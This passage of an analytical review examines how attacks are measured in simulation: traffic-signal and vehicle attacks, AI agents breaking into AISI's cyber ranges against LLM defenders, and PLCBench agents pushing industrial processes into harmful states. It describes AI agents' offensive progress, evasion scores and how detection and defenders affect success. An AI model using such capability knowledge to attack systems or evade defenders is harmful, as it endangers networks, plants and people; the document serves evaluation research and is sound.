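The attacker's ignorance of the control logic may not fully explain why the damage was about 20% rather than 68%, because the studies differ in other ways. Huang and colleagues used another simulator and a simplified junction with the same traffic in every direction. Their attacker's imitation of the control logic was also very good. When they used it to run the lights without any false data, delay rose by only 1.5%. The attacker also tried to change the timing of the lights as much as possible, which may not cause the most delay. The 19% and 23% are results for one kind of outsider,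 and another might do more damage.

Both I-SIG studies simulated a single junction, so drivers could not avoid the jam by taking another route. The simulations also included no traffic control staff who could notice the problem and switch the lights to a fixed timetable. These omissions probably matter little in the first few minutes of an attack, but more in a simulation of an hour or longer. The AISI cyber ranges without active defenders have a similar gap.

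Human drivers cannot always intervene in time, however. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites a demonstration in which an altered patch of road made a lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could react. Adding an attentive driver to that simulation would not have changed the result, unless the simulated driver reacted unrealistically fast.

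In research on power grids, conclusions about simulated attacks have changed with the defences included and the attacker's assumed knowledge. *BlackIoT* simulated an attacker who controls large numbers of high-wattage appliances and changes their electricity use. The simulations produced local power cuts and, in the worst cases, large-scale blackouts. Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, objected that this left out protections that grids already have, such as automatically disconnecting some customers when demand exceeds supply. With these protections included, large blackouts no longer seemed likely. *MaDIoT 2.0* then challenged this conclusion by simulating an attacker who knew more about the grid than Huang and colleagues had assumed.

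### What an average hides

Suppose two attacks each add an average of 30 seconds to 100 trips. One adds 30 seconds to every trip, which few drivers would notice. The other adds 50 minutes to a single trip and nothing to the rest. If that trip is an ambulance's, the second attack is much worse, even though the average delay is the same.

The 6.7% success rate on production cars is an average of this kind. Three of the four cars tested never failed to recognise a sign, and the fourth failed every time it met either of two particular altered stop signs, so no car's own failure rate was close to 6.7%.

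In the I-SIG experiments, the most damaging attack nearly tripled total delay when half or three-quarters of the cars were connected. The total doesn't show how unevenly the delay was spread across cars. In one run, the queue of cars waiting to turn left overflowed its lane and blocked the cars behind it. Of the nearly 600 cars that arrived after that, about half needed nearly three minutes for a trip that normally took about 28 seconds, and 22% needed more than seven minutes.

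Severe outcomes can be just as misleading when quoted alone. The seven-minute trips seem to come from the worst-affected approach in a single run, although every run of this attack blocked at least one approach. Chen and colleagues extend the figure to a road with several junctions, where they say a 10-minute trip could take more than two hours. That would require attackers to jam every junction and the same driver to be among the most delayed 22% at each.

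Averaging over time can also make a dangerous attack look harmless, because a car that swerves badly for one second during a one-minute run has a small average deviation. The largest deviation can make a harmless attack look dangerous, because it may be only a momentary fluctuation in the simulation. *ReasonBreak* uses a compromise, counting an attack as successful only if the average extra deviation stays above a threshold over several consecutive time steps.

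### When the simulation is too small

Chen and colleagues first estimated the damage by attacking I-SIG at separate moments, each starting from a snapshot of normal traffic. They then simulated an hour of continuous attack on a model of a real junction, with traffic based on their own count from video.

The most damaging attack had more than five times the effect estimated from the snapshots. Cars it delayed were still in the queue when the lights next changed, so it could delay them again. Another attack had only about half the estimated effect, raising delay by 4.8%, because the traffic had often changed by the time the false data arrived. Since the estimates were too low for one attack and too high for the other, the team could not have corrected them by adding a safety margin.

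The length of the run mattered too. In the run with the blocked lane, the jam began after about 19 minutes, so a 15-minute simulation would have missed it. The map may also have been too small to show all the damage. On one side it ended after 220 metres because there was another junction nearby, and a real queue of that length could have blocked that junction as well.

A project funded by the US Department of Transportation tried to capture such cascading effects. In *Cybersecurity Testbed for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CAVs)*, Ukkusuri, Cardenas and colleagues (2025) joined CARLA, which simulates a small area in detail, to METS-R SIM, which simulates city traffic and vehicle fleets in the rest of the network. They used the platform and some separate radio hardware to study five classes of attack.

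| Attack | Some of the metrics listed | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Erratic braking by the first car in a platoon | Smallest gap, time to collision, reduction in completed trips | The cars behind braked abruptly; with 100 other vehicles on the road, fewer reached their destinations |
| False safety messages | Hardest braking, time to recover speed, delay in the queue | The target car braked abruptly, and nine cars behind it slowed down too |
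| Manipulated route guidance | Average and 95th-percentile travel time, distance | No significant delay on 200 trips from JFK airport to Manhattan; in a separate test, cars took detours |
| Fake ride bookings | Passenger waiting time, distance driven empty | Idle vehicles gathered near the false pickup area |
| Flooding a receiver with messages | Median and 95th-percentile message delay, lost messages | Delays grew above 500 messages a second, and the receiver lost messages at 1,000 |

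The list of metrics is good because it covers several steps between a message and its effect on traffic, and includes 95th percentiles, which reveal bad outcomes that an average would hide. But the report presents its results mostly as graphs and descriptions, and gives no values for many of the metrics. For instance, it shows that fake bookings drew vehicles to one part of the city, but not how much longer real passengers had to wait.

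The team tested only the flooding attack on physical equipment. The messages travelled over a local network to a roadside receiver, so the thresholds describe that receiver and its software. They do not show how a busy radio channel would behave or whether a car would brake too late.

Ukkusuri and colleagues call the case studies proof-of-concept evidence. They have not fully connected a radio network simulator, so the platform may omit realistic communication delays. They leave systematic measurement across repeated runs, more realistic scenarios and broader tests with real hardware to future work. Their results support the claim that a disturbance can spread from one car to the traffic around it, but not an estimate of how far it would spread in a real city.

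The route-guidance attack made the main crossings into Manhattan look congested. The team concluded that this would not cause significant delay, because the number of cars that arrived stayed high. But that number would also stay high if every trip took longer and still finished before the run ended. The remaining roads might also easily absorb 200 diverted cars but not several thousand.

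## AI agents attacking simulated computer networks

In the traffic studies, researchers chose an attack and measured the damage, whereas evaluators using a cyber range give an LLM agent a goal, let it choose its attacks and measure how far it gets. Its progress depends on its skill, but also on how long the evaluators let it keep trying and whether anyone tries to stop it.

### One run on The Last Ones

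AISI's best-known range is The Last Ones, a simulated company network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes it as having about 20 machines in four subnets, which are sections of a network with limited connections between them. The agent starts with access to the network and must steal data from a protected internal database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for all of them.

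AISI gave the agent a Linux machine with standard security-testing software and some extra cyber tools, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from the range.

AISI limits the agent to 100 million tokens per run on this range. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, often short words or parts of longer ones. A model cannot process that much text at once, so the program that runs it condenses earlier work during the run. A full-length run with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, cost roughly $85.

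The 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones, so evaluators can see how far an unfinished run got. The steps vary in difficulty, so an agent that completes 16 of them is not necessarily halfway to finishing. The same model can take a different path on each run, so AISI usually averages the results of ten runs.

A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI's paper on the two ranges, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, none of which finished either range.

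### The first complete attacks

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs. It completed an average of 22 steps, and the next-best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps that Mythos Preview completed, so the other seven runs averaged about 18, only slightly more than the older model's average. Most of the difference between the two models therefore came from the three complete runs.

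AISI then tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, the first completions of the industrial range. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. AISI points out that later versions of one model can noticeably change its estimate of what the best models can do, so a result applies only to the version tested.

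A long chain of steps also magnifies small improvements. Suppose all 32 steps are equally hard and a single failure ends the run. An agent would then need to succeed at 96.3% of steps to finish 30% of its runs, and at 98.4% to finish 60%, so a modest gain in reliability could double the number of complete attacks. These figures are only illustrative, because real agents can retry a step and real steps differ in difficulty. The network's owner would care about complete attacks, but anyone judging how much the model has improved should also look at the individual steps.

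Neither range had active defenders at the time, and the agents lost nothing by setting off alarms, hence AISI's caution about well-defended networks.

### How much ten runs can show

Ten runs are not many. A standard way to express the uncertainty is a Wilson interval, which gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For a share *p* of successes in *n* runs, the 95% interval is

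(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For 3 successes in 10 runs this comes to (0.300 + 0.192 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, or about 11% to 60%.

| Model | Range | Complete runs | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
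| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |

The first two intervals overlap a great deal. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, their nine successes in 20 runs would split six to three or more unevenly about 37% of the time by chance. The completions of The Last Ones are therefore weak evidence that the newer version is better. Cooling Tower strengthens the case, since only the newer version finished it.

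More runs would narrow the interval. With 30 successes in 100 runs, it would be 22% to 40%. But the interval covers only the variation between repeated attempts on the same network. A thousand runs on The Last Ones would not show how the model would perform on a different network, just as an intrusion detector's score on one car did not predict its score on another. For the same reason, AISI treats comparisons based on its few ranges as weaker evidence than those based on its larger set of short tasks.

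Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, the probability that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 83%. At the ends of the interval, that probability would be about 43% or 99%. This assumes that failure has no consequences, as on AISI's early ranges. In a company with a security team, a failed attempt might lead someone to fix the weakness that the next one needed.

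### Budgets that stop a run too early

Some runs fail because the agent runs out of tokens. In AISI's paper on its two ranges, progress grew *log-linearly* with the token budget, so each tenfold increase added roughly the same number of steps, and it showed no sign of levelling off. Suppose an agent averages 10 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million. If the trend continued, it would average 22 with a billion, at ten times the cost. An agent's average therefore depends on the token budget as much as on the agent itself.

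AISI and Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber capabilities, worked together on *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* and concluded that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. AISI has since run similar tests in software engineering, mathematics, academic work and healthcare. According to the technology news site The Decoder, all the models reached their limit on a medical benchmark within the standard budget, and extra tokens helped most on tasks where agents could check their own work. Attacking a computer is often such a task, because the agent can see whether an attempt worked.

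AISI's short cyber tasks give the clearest example of a token limit causing a failure. AISI normally limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Six of the tasks would take a human expert more than eight hours. Within the limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt, but not the sixth. Without the limit, it solved the sixth on every attempt too.

AISI keeps the limit anyway because, without it, the newest models pass too many of the tasks for AISI to estimate how long a task they can handle. With the limit, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of task models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Keeping the budget fixed is a sensible way to measure change over time but a poor guide to what a well-funded attacker could do.

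Removing the limit gets expensive for long tasks. AISI found that an agent typically needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a human a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. At the price of the Opus 4.6 runs, a billion tokens would cost $850, and the evaluators would want at least ten runs. This relationship is rough, though. Mythos Preview solved all six of the eight-hour tasks within 2.5 million tokens each, far fewer than the relationship would suggest.

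### Where runs stop

A completion rate does not show where failed runs stopped. The first version of Mythos Preview, for example, got stuck in the IT part of Cooling Tower. Suppose one agent has a 10% chance of getting through the IT part and a 90% chance of then completing the industrial part, while a second agent has a 90% chance at the IT part and a 10% chance at the industrial part. Both would complete 9% of their runs, but the first would pose a much greater risk to a plant whose office network an attacker already controls. Evaluators could tell the two agents apart by starting some runs at the industrial part.

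Logs can show where an agent stopped without showing why. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the model's progress whether it lacked the technical skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

Sometimes an agent scores poorly because of technical failures outside its control. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 ten times on a commercial training network with 27 flags to find. Eight of the runs ended with no more than one flag because the connection dropped or a tool froze. An average over all ten would mostly have measured the reliability of the connection. The team instead reported the best run, which found 8 flags, but the best of ten runs overstates an agent's typical performance.

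*Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, 2026), from Canada's National Research Council, is a more systematic attempt to explain failures. It tested a system in which a model plans the attack, a program carries out its commands, and the same model, in a separate role, judges whether each step worked. In two scenarios on a simulated company network, the agent had to get from its first machine to better-protected ones. In some runs, a human expert supplied an ordered list of subtasks. In others, the model wrote its own list, or had to explore the network and decide everything for itself.

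The team kept the run that got furthest for each combination of model, scenario and level of help. Five other language models then read the full record of the run and each chose the main obstacle. In the first scenario, the results for the four models with the most complete data seemed to follow a pattern:

- With the expert's list, the main obstacle was usually carrying out the plan, for example because the agent built a command incorrectly. This was the leading diagnosis for three models, and it tied with planning for the fourth.
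- With their own lists, all four models struggled mainly with planning. They often assumed that they had something they needed, such as valid login details, without checking.

The second scenario did not fit this pattern. Agents given the expert's list were held back mostly by poor planning and a failure to change course, while agents using the models' own lists struggled mostly with carrying out commands. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that an agent given a plan will make only technical mistakes. No agent reached the last three of the expert's ten subtasks in this scenario, so the runs provide no evidence about whether the models could have done them. The same is true of the industrial part of Cooling Tower.

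Many agents did not learn from failure. In the second scenario, all 20 verdicts on the runs with the expert's list were that the agent had not meaningfully changed its approach. For example, an agent might switch tools but keep the assumption that had caused its first attempt to fail. In at least one case in the first scenario, however, Opus 4.5 abandoned a failing approach, tried a different one and reached the goal.

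The test system also caused some of the trouble. Depending on the scenario and level of help, between 72% and 100% of the verdicts mentioned a contribution from the system around the agent. The model that checked each step sometimes treated a program starting as proof that it had worked, so the agent moved on without completing the step. A better checker might have helped some of these agents get further, but Lohrasbi and colleagues did not test one.

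These diagnoses are tentative. The judges were language models, and no human checked their conclusions. In 11 of the 23 runs in the main comparison, fewer than four of the five judges agreed on the main obstacle. The study also kept only the best runs, so it cannot show how common each obstacle is. All four models tested predate Mythos Preview, and newer ones may get stuck in different places or not at all.

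### A range without a planted route

The Last Ones has a deliberately designed route of weaknesses from the starting point to the goal. A determined searcher would find similar routes in many real networks, though no one planned them. AISI's newest range has no deliberately designed route.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes Zero Energy as the institute's hardest range so far. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Its protections include separate administrative domains for the office, management and research networks, a dedicated machine for the most sensitive administration, and security software on the computers (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). AISI told the agent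 only its goal, which was to gain administrative control of the research domain.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault ended a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The Wilson intervals for the success rates start at 76% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 74% for GPT-6 Astra, so both models could still fail in a fair number of runs. The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol is very unlikely to be due to chance. Even if AISI had run Sol only three times, chance would produce such a clean split about once in 455 times.

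GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73 million tokens and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took just over five hours, which some coverage contrasted with the five months AISI spent creating the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it, and does not show how long human attackers would need.

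When a range has no planted attack route, there is no ready-made solution to show that the goal can be reached. Sol's failures alone would have left that question open, but the Astra runs showed that the goal was reachable. AISI adds that Sol might also have reached it with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

How the agents succeeded is probably the most important finding. AISI reports that both Astra models did "original and experimental security research", forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. Nobody had written a solution that the models could have learned in training, so the result is better evidence that they can handle an unfamiliar network, although it comes from only one network.

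The result is weaker evidence that the agents can break into a company from outside, because a mistake in the network's configuration gave them more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but AISI considers them equivalent to an attacker who already has a foothold in the network. The next version of the range will test starting from outside the network and starting from inside it separately.

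The range also differs from most real networks in other ways. AISI switched off one of Windows's built-in protections because it did not work well inside the layers of virtual machines, which made the target easier. The computers lacked software updates from September 2026 onwards. The range had no cloud services or real users, so the agents had fewer ways in but also less to search through. OpenAI's usual safeguards against misuse were off, so the results describe what the models can do rather than what they will do for a member of the public.

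Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) evaluated one of the same models and found that it could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets, but not in "fully hardened" ones. This result and the Zero Energy result can easily both be right, even though they appear to differ. Zero Energy was also hardened, but the word has no fixed meaning, and the two organisations used different targets.

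Irregular's evasion scores are more informative. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, so Astra was hardly better at evasion on this test, even though it beat Zero Energy in every completed run and Sol never did. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security staff watching for intruders, so Astra's much better performance there may not carry over to a network with such staff.

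### When someone fights back

Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders. They point out that AI may be helping defenders, which a test of attackers alone leaves out. They warn, however, that adding defenders makes a test far more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on how good the defenders are.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried a cheaper solution, in which other LLM agents do the defending. The defending agents could tighten security settings, watch for signs of an intruder and respond. The attacker was Claude Opus 4.6 throughout. In one set of experiments, it had 60 minutes to collect flags from two simulated networks:

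| Defence | 6-machine network | 30-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 flags | 20 of 30 flags |
| One agent protecting one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A separate agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent controlling all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Protecting a single machine did little, since the attacker could use another with the same weakness. The researchers' score overstates the benefit of this defence. They credit an agent guarding a database server on the larger network with preventing the capture of 33% of the flags because the attacker missed 10 of the 30, but the attacker also missed 10 when there was no defender.

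On the larger network, the defenders achieved the zeros by blocking connections so broadly that the attacker could not reach any server. A company that did the same would probably shut out its customers and staff, so a fair score for a defence would also reflect how much normal work could continue.

The team then moved to two professional training exercises, where the defenders had a map of the network, the administrators' passwords and a 30-minute head start. The first exercise simulated a company. With no defender, the attacker needed just over four hours to take over 11 of the 13 machines it found. When Opus 4.6 defended the network, the attacker took over 6 machines in 12 hours, but it still gained control of the company's Windows domain. The defender had changed many passwords but had left the monitoring system poorly protected, and the attacker exploited that.

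The longer time suggests that the defender made a difference. The lower number of machines is weaker evidence, because the researchers compared it with the attacker's better result from two undefended sessions. In the other, the attacker also got only 6 machines, after some of the workstations crashed.

In the second exercise, which simulated a healthcare provider and a government agency, the attacker compromised 16 machines when there was no defender and none when Opus 4.6 defended the network. The undefended attack lasted about 48 hours over several sessions, while the defended run ended after less than seven hours, when the attacker had stopped making progress. When a smaller model, alias2-mini, took over the defence, it put some of its protections on the wrong machine, but the attacker still compromised nothing in over four and a half hours. The researchers attribute that result mainly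 to strong passwords and other protections that were already in place, which may also explain part of Opus 4.6's success as a defender.

The paper's abstract gives the attacker's success rate against defenders as between 0% and 55%. That range fits the more effective defences but leaves out two results. The attacker captured between 60% and 70% of the flags against the agents that protected one machine, and when alias2-mini defended the simulated company, the attacker took the same 11 machines as it had unopposed. The study contains only one defended run for each combination of professional exercise and defending model, so a second run could have gone differently. It does show that an active defender can stop an agent that easily beats the same network when it is undefended, and that having a defender is not enough on its own.

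Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues see another advantage in using AI for both attack and defence, because the defence then improves along with the attack and the test stays difficult. However, this makes progress harder to measure. If the attacker's success rate stays at 50% for two years, neither side may have improved, or both may have improved enormously. To track the attacker's progress, evaluators need to keep the defender the same, but to judge how dangerous a model is today, they need a defender as good as the ones it would face.

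### Why the errors do not cancel out

AISI describes the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of what the models can do in that range, because better software around the model or a human helper could improve the results, and a larger token budget could let the agent finish some attacks that were counted as failures. But the models might succeed less often against a real company, where a security team would stop some of the attacks that succeed in a range without defenders.

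The two errors affect different claims and can even work against each other, so they do not cancel out. Suppose a security team has a 5% chance each hour of noticing an intruder and shutting it out. An attack lasting 15.4 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra, would escape notice about 45% of the time. One lasting 42.6 hours, the median for GPT-6 Astra, would escape notice only about 11% of the time. On Zero Energy, where nobody was watching for intruders, both models had perfect records and the difference in speed mainly affected cost. A larger token budget might help an agent solve a harder problem, but it would also give defenders more time to find the agent.

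Real security teams do not detect intruders at a constant rate. An agent that expects to be watched may also work more slowly to avoid detection, which the agents on AISI's early ranges had no reason to do.

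## AI agents and industrial controllers with a simulated plant

On AISI's Zero Energy range, an agent succeeded as soon as it gained administrative control of the research domain. In an industrial plant, an attacker who controlled the computers would still have to push a process into a dangerous state to do physical harm, and keep it there while a PLC reads the sensors several times a second and acts to counter the disturbance.

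In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM agents can do this. They connected real PLCs to simulated processes, gave an agent network access to one PLC at a time and measured how far the agent got.

### Four controllers and four processes

The team used commercial PLCs from four manufacturers, each with its own way of communicating over a network. The simulated processes were a tank with a controlled water level, a heated process with a controlled temperature, a tank in which level and temperature affect each other, and four connected tanks. The team paired each PLC with each process, which made 16 combinations. Five models attempted every combination three times, for 240 runs in total.

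PLCBench is a hardware-in-the-loop test in which the PLC and the simulated process exchange readings and commands every 100 milliseconds. That interval caused problems in some of the braking examples, but tanks fill and heat much more slowly. In the team's own attacks on the processes, the full effect took between 50 seconds and nearly six minutes to develop.

The agent received the PLC's network address, a short description of the process and a harmful goal, such as raising the water level and holding it there for 30 seconds. It could write and run programs, use public software for communicating with PLCs, and request readings from the process. It had to work out how to communicate with this PLC, which of its stored values affected the process, and how the control program would respond. A run ended after 100 actions or an hour, unless the agent stopped earlier.

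### Ruling out a faulty test

Much of PLCBench's design serves to rule out testbed faults, including values that a real PLC keeps between runs.

The team ran admission tests on each combination before any agent attacked it. They confirmed that readings and commands were flowing around the loop, and that a program in the agent's sandbox could communicate with the PLC. For the no-attack baseline, they left the system running for an hour and required that no harmful state appear. For the known-solution check, they ran a script, hidden from the agents, that used full knowledge of the set-up to reach the harmful state. They repeated the tests after any change that could affect the results.

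Between runs, a program restored the process and the PLC's stored values, read the values back and blocked the next run if any were wrong. The team discarded and repeated any run in which the equipment failed. They counted a model's refusal to attack as a failed run, so a low score may partly reflect refusals.

The team captured network traffic outside the agent's sandbox and logged the true state of the simulated process, so the log would stay accurate even if an agent gave the PLC a false sensor reading. Fixed rules turned these records into scores, without relying on the agent's own claims or on a person or language model to judge whether an attack had worked.

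The known-solution check admits only combinations in which the attack is possible, so the experiment excluded any control program that made the harmful state unreachable. The success rates therefore apply to systems the team already knew to be vulnerable, and they do not show how common such systems are.

### Six stages

The team scored each run by the stages it reached:

| Stage | What the records had to show | Runs | Share of 240 |
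|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The agent identified the PLC's network service | 191 | 80% |
| Read | The PLC returned valid data | 142 | 59% |
| Write | The PLC accepted a new value | 141 | 59% |
| Process-relevant write | The control loop uses that value | 137 | 57% |
| Disturbance | The process stayed in a warning state for 5 seconds | 115 | 48% |
| Sustained effect | The process met the full harmful goal for 30 seconds | 75 | 31% |

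Counting every accepted write as a success gives a success rate of 59%, while counting only sustained effects gives 31%. The difference is 66 runs in which the PLC accepted a value but the agent did not achieve its goal. In 4 of them, the agent never changed a value that the control loop uses. In 22, it changed a relevant value but did not disturb the process for long enough. In the other 40, it disturbed the process but could not hold it in the required state. An accepted write can fail to have a lasting effect if the PLC overwrites the value moments later or its safety logic pushes the process back towards normal.

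The choice of stage also affects how the models compare. Each model had 48 runs:

| Model | Accepted write | Disturbance | Sustained effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 40 | 40 | 38 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29 | 25 | 15 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 24 | 16 | 9 |
| Sonnet 5 | 24 | 14 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 | 20 | 5 |

The last three models were equally successful at getting writes accepted, and GPT-5.5 was 1.7 times as successful as DeepSeek. GPT-5.5 was 7.6 times as successful as DeepSeek at sustaining effects. DeepSeek was better than Kimi and Sonnet at disturbing a process but worse than both at holding it in the harmful state, so an evaluation that stopped at the fifth stage would have ranked these models differently.

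An earlier stage may be more useful to report than the last one. A disturbance of a few seconds might spoil a batch of chemicals or make a plant shut itself down, and an operator worried about that would care more about the 48% than the 31%. PLCBench was also unlikely to capture accidents like the one in which a network scan set a robot arm swinging, because the team told agents to keep their traffic slow to avoid degrading the PLCs.

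### What the 31% averages together

Of the 165 runs that did not achieve a sustained effect, 98 ended before the agent had read any valid data from the PLC. Two PLCs accounted for 96 of these. On one, the agents found the network service in all 60 runs but read valid data in only 12. On the other, they found the service in only 12 runs, and read valid data in all 12. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemini ever read valid data from either PLC. The team's hidden script had worked on both PLCs, so the task was possible on each.

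The overall success rate therefore depends heavily on which PLCs the laboratory used. Agents achieved a sustained effect in 48% of runs on the two easier PLCs and 14% on the two harder ones. The choice of models matters at least as much. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 79% of its runs, while the other four models combined succeeded in 19% of theirs. A laboratory with different PLCs could have followed the same procedure and reported an overall rate of 15% or 50%.

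Results also varied with the simulated process. After a process-relevant write, agents achieved a sustained effect in 74% of runs on the single water tank, but in only 33% on the four connected tanks. In the four-tank system, the agent had to raise the level in one tank while keeping another within a set range, and the pumps and connections made it hard to change one level without changing the other.

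Zhou and colleagues report at least one success in 15 runs for each of the 16 combinations. This is good evidence that the attacks are possible, but in two combinations only one of the 15 runs succeeded. GPT-5.5 on its own succeeded at least once in every combination, and in all three attempts in nine of them. An attacker who can try again may need only one success, but the number of combinations in which every attempt succeeded is a better measure of the agent's reliability.

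Many failed runs also reached the action limit. On the PLC whose service every agent found, 40 of the 48 runs that never obtained data used all 100 actions. GPT-5.5 had 28 successes after 50 actions and 38 after 100. A larger budget would probably have raised success rates, as it did on AISI's ranges, although an agent that keeps repeating the same mistake would gain little.

### Which layer needed to be real?

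Real PLCs are expensive and slow to work with, so it would be useful to know when software can replace them. The team ran a further 60 tests with a software controller and the same four processes:

| Result | Software controller | Physical PLCs |
|---|---|---|
| Process-relevant write | 60 of 60 (100%) | 137 of 240 (57%) |
| Sustained effect, all runs | 30 of 60 (50%) | 75 of 240 (31%) |
| Sustained effect after a process-relevant write | 30 of 60 (50%) | 75 of 137 (55%) |

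The attack looked easier overall on the software controller than on the real ones, but only because every agent got as far as a process-relevant write on it. After that point, success rates were similar. Results from the software controller were therefore about the same as those from the real ones on whether an agent can turn control of a relevant value into a physical effect, but they would have been badly misleading about whether an agent can gain that control starting from network access.

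This comparison is skewed because GPT-5.5, the strongest model, reached a process-relevant write on the physical PLCs more often than the other models did. It accounts for 40 of the 137 physical runs that got that far (29%), but only 20% of the software runs. Without it, the success rate after a process-relevant write is higher on the software controller (42%) than on the physical PLCs (38%), reversing the order. Both gaps are small, so "about the same" is still a fair summary, but the 55% isn't evidence that real PLCs are easier to exploit. The comparison is also weaker for one of the four processes, where the software runs used different versions of two of the models.

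The four physical PLCs each had a different type of network interface, and only one had the same type as the software controller. On that PLC, agents achieved a sustained effect in 32 of 60 runs, compared with 30 of 60 on the software controller. This suggests that the unfamiliar interfaces caused most of the difficulty on the physical PLCs and the hardware itself caused little. If so, emulators that reproduced all four interfaces might have given much the same results at lower cost. But this evidence comes from one PLC, and because no two PLCs shared an interface type, the experiment can't separate the effect of the interface from that of everything else about the device.

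The similar success rates after a process-relevant write also do not show that the simulated plants are realistic, because the software and physical tests used the same process models. Both sets of CyberVAN runs likewise used the same simulated radios.

### How much the agent could see

In another set of tests, the team gave agents more information about the process, including intermediate values from the control loop and short summaries of recent readings. These tests used the two easier PLCs and three of the four processes, and each of the 90 runs was matched with an earlier run that had the standard information. Among runs in which the agent made a process-relevant write, the share that achieved a sustained effect rose from 44% (38 of 86) to 64% (57 of 89) with the extra information. Agents reached the PLC's data in every run under both conditions, so the extra information helped them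 control the process rather than gain access to the data.

The average understates the benefit to weaker models because GPT-5.5 had already succeeded in all 18 of its matched runs and could not improve. The other four models' combined successes rose from 20 to 39 out of 72. The gain was largest in the tank whose level and temperature affect each other, where total successes rose from 13 to 24 out of 30.

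The assumption about how much the agent can see therefore affects the result. Which version is more realistic depends on what the attacker has already broken into. An attacker who controls the operators' screens may see a great deal, while one who can reach only the PLC may see less than the agents did even under the standard condition, because those agents could request limited readings taken directly from the simulated process. The team withheld these readings altogether in only two runs, one of which succeeded, and two runs are too few to show how much the readings mattered.

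Zhou and colleagues suggest that plant operators separate access to detailed monitoring data from permission to change the PLC's values. The results give this some support because the same data that helps an operator keep a process stable also helped the agents move it to a different state. The team did not test this or any of their other proposed defences.

### What the simulated plants leave out

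The process models are small sets of deterministic equations. They are adequate for testing whether an agent can work against a control loop, but the team did not compare them with real tanks, and they do not model damage. A "sustained effect" means that the simulated level or temperature stayed in the target range for 30 seconds. A real tank in that state might overflow, crack or suffer no harm.

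The simulated readings reach the PLC over its network connection, whereas many real sensors are wired to a PLC's input terminals. False readings may therefore be easier to introduce in PLCBench than in some plants. The study does not separate successes that relied on false readings from the rest.

No human operators were watching the plant either. The average run lasted about half an hour, which might give an operator time to notice an odd reading and take over by hand. Real plants may also have mechanical protections, such as relief valves, that no network command can override. Adding these safeguards could lower the success rates considerably, but we can't tell by how much from this experiment.

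The agents also began with a network connection to the PLC. In a real attack, they would first have to get through the office network and any barriers between it and the plant, which is where the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck on AISI's Cooling Tower range. GPT-5.5's 79% success rate covers only the last part of an attack. The chance of completing a whole attack would be lower, and how much lower depends on how well the plant protects its network.

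Some of the test conditions made the attacks harder, though. The rules, which wouldn't bind a real attacker, barred agents from changing the control program or restarting the PLC. The team also assigned each agent a particular harmful state to reach, while a real attacker could look for the easiest one. On the other hand, the team told agents that the goal was achievable, which would encourage them to persist where a real attacker might give up.

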